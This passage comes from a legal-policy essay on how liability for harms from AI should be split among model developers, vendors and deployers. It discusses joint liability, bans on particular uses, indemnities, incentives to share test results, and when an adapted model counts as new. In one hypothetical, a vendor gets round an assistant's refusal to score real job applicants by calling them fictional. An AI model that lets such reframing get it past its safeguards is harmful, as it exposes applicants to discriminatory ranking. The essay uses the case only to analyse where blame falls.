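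*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) prefers a model from American law on cleaning up polluted sites, in which each contributor pays its own share and has the burden of proving otherwise. Victims avoid having to make a difficult proof, but they aren't fully compensated if one contributor is insolvent. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's new AI law also divides liability by relative fault in some discrimination cases.

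Bertolini considers joint liability insufficient when the cause of harm is uncertain, and proposes instead that the victim sue one operator, who can then recover money from the other parties involved. This is simple if one company clearly controls the system and profits from it. But the vendor and the pharmacy chain both control and profit from the medicines adviser, so the law would have to name one of them in advance.

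A sensible combination would make the vendor and the developer jointly liable to the victim when both contributed to the harm, then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. This would still give the vendor a reason to test and the developer a reason to fix the shared flaw.

### Uses that the terms forbid

Suppose a developer's website offers recruiters a gallery of ready-made prompts for ranking applicants, while its terms of use forbid using the model for hiring decisions. Letting the ban protect the developer would be unfair, because the developer invites this use and collects fees from it. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the developer communicates a use plan through the gallery that the ban contradicts.

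Letting a ban remove the developer's liability would also create bad incentives. A ban takes almost no effort to write, so the developer would have no reason to spend €500,000 on the shared flaw. Hacker and Holweg note that developers can be liable for failing to guard against misuse they could have foreseen, and a company almost certainly foresees a use that it advertises.

A developer's ban on a use deserves more weight if the developer enforces it. If the assistant refuses to score real applicants, and a vendor gets around this by describing them as fictional, the vendor should bear most of the resulting loss. The hardest case is a developer that neither promotes the use nor tries to stop it. A court could consider how easily the developer could have noticed the use, but closer monitoring would also require the developer to read more of its customers' prompts.

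Contracts can also move liability between the companies. Williams and colleagues point out that terms of service may include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make the company responsible for layers it can't control. Similarly, if 200 vendors promise to cover losses from the shared flaw, that doesn't enable any of them to fix it.

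The market can solve this only if the 200 firms can tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one, and for that they need test results. Each firm should then be willing to pay up to €5,000 more for a repaired model, which would add up to twice the cost of the repair.

### Should sharing test results reduce liability?

A developer that shares useful test results should be less liable for the failures those results help others prevent. If it warns that the model often gets children's doses wrong, and a vendor sells a children's dosing adviser without testing it, most of the blame shifts to the vendor. Reducing liability for developers that share information may also work better than only requiring them to share it. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if they find that requirement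 uncertain or excessive.

Publishing a description of the shared flaw shouldn't reduce the developer's liability for it as much as fixing it would. Publishing might cost €20,000 and fixing €500,000, so if both reduced liability equally, the developer would publish and leave the €1 million of losses in place. The exception would be a warning that lets firms avoid the flaw cheaply, for example by sending certain questions to a pharmacist.

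Courts also need to avoid penalizing developers for testing. If a bad test result increases a developer's liability by proving that it knew about a problem, the developer is safer not testing. Developers should therefore be liable for problems that a reasonable test would have found, whether or not they ran one.

### Does liability depend on whether the system is new?

Hacker and Holweg want the law to treat a "new provider" under the AI Act as a "new manufacturer" under product liability law, so that one decision determines both statuses. In their view, a system prompt doesn't usually modify a model substantially, but it can if it introduces or amplifies a major risk, for example by telling the model to deceive people. They also say that ordinary duties of care apply to anyone who customises a model, whether or not they count as a provider. A vendor that removes warnings could therefore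 owe damages even if it hasn't created a new system.

The cost calculation also comes out the same whether the firms created 200 new systems or used one old system in 200 ways. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) supports rules that trace an action along the supply chain and give each party the share of responsibility it can bear, but says current rules don't trace the chain far enough.

Treating an adapted model as a new system is still a useful legal shortcut, because a victim who can identify its manufacturer knows whom to sue without first working out who could have prevented the harm. But it becomes a problem if it automatically releases everyone further up the supply chain, including the original developer, from liability.

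Hacker and Holweg come close to this when they argue that, for discrimination, a substantial modification breaks the link to the original developer unless the original model produces the same or very similar discriminatory output. With that exception, liability depends more on test results than on whether the system is classed as new. If the base model already marks down women with career gaps, its developer should share liability for the CV ranker even if the ranker is a new system. The vendor should pay if only its template causes the problem, even if the system is old.
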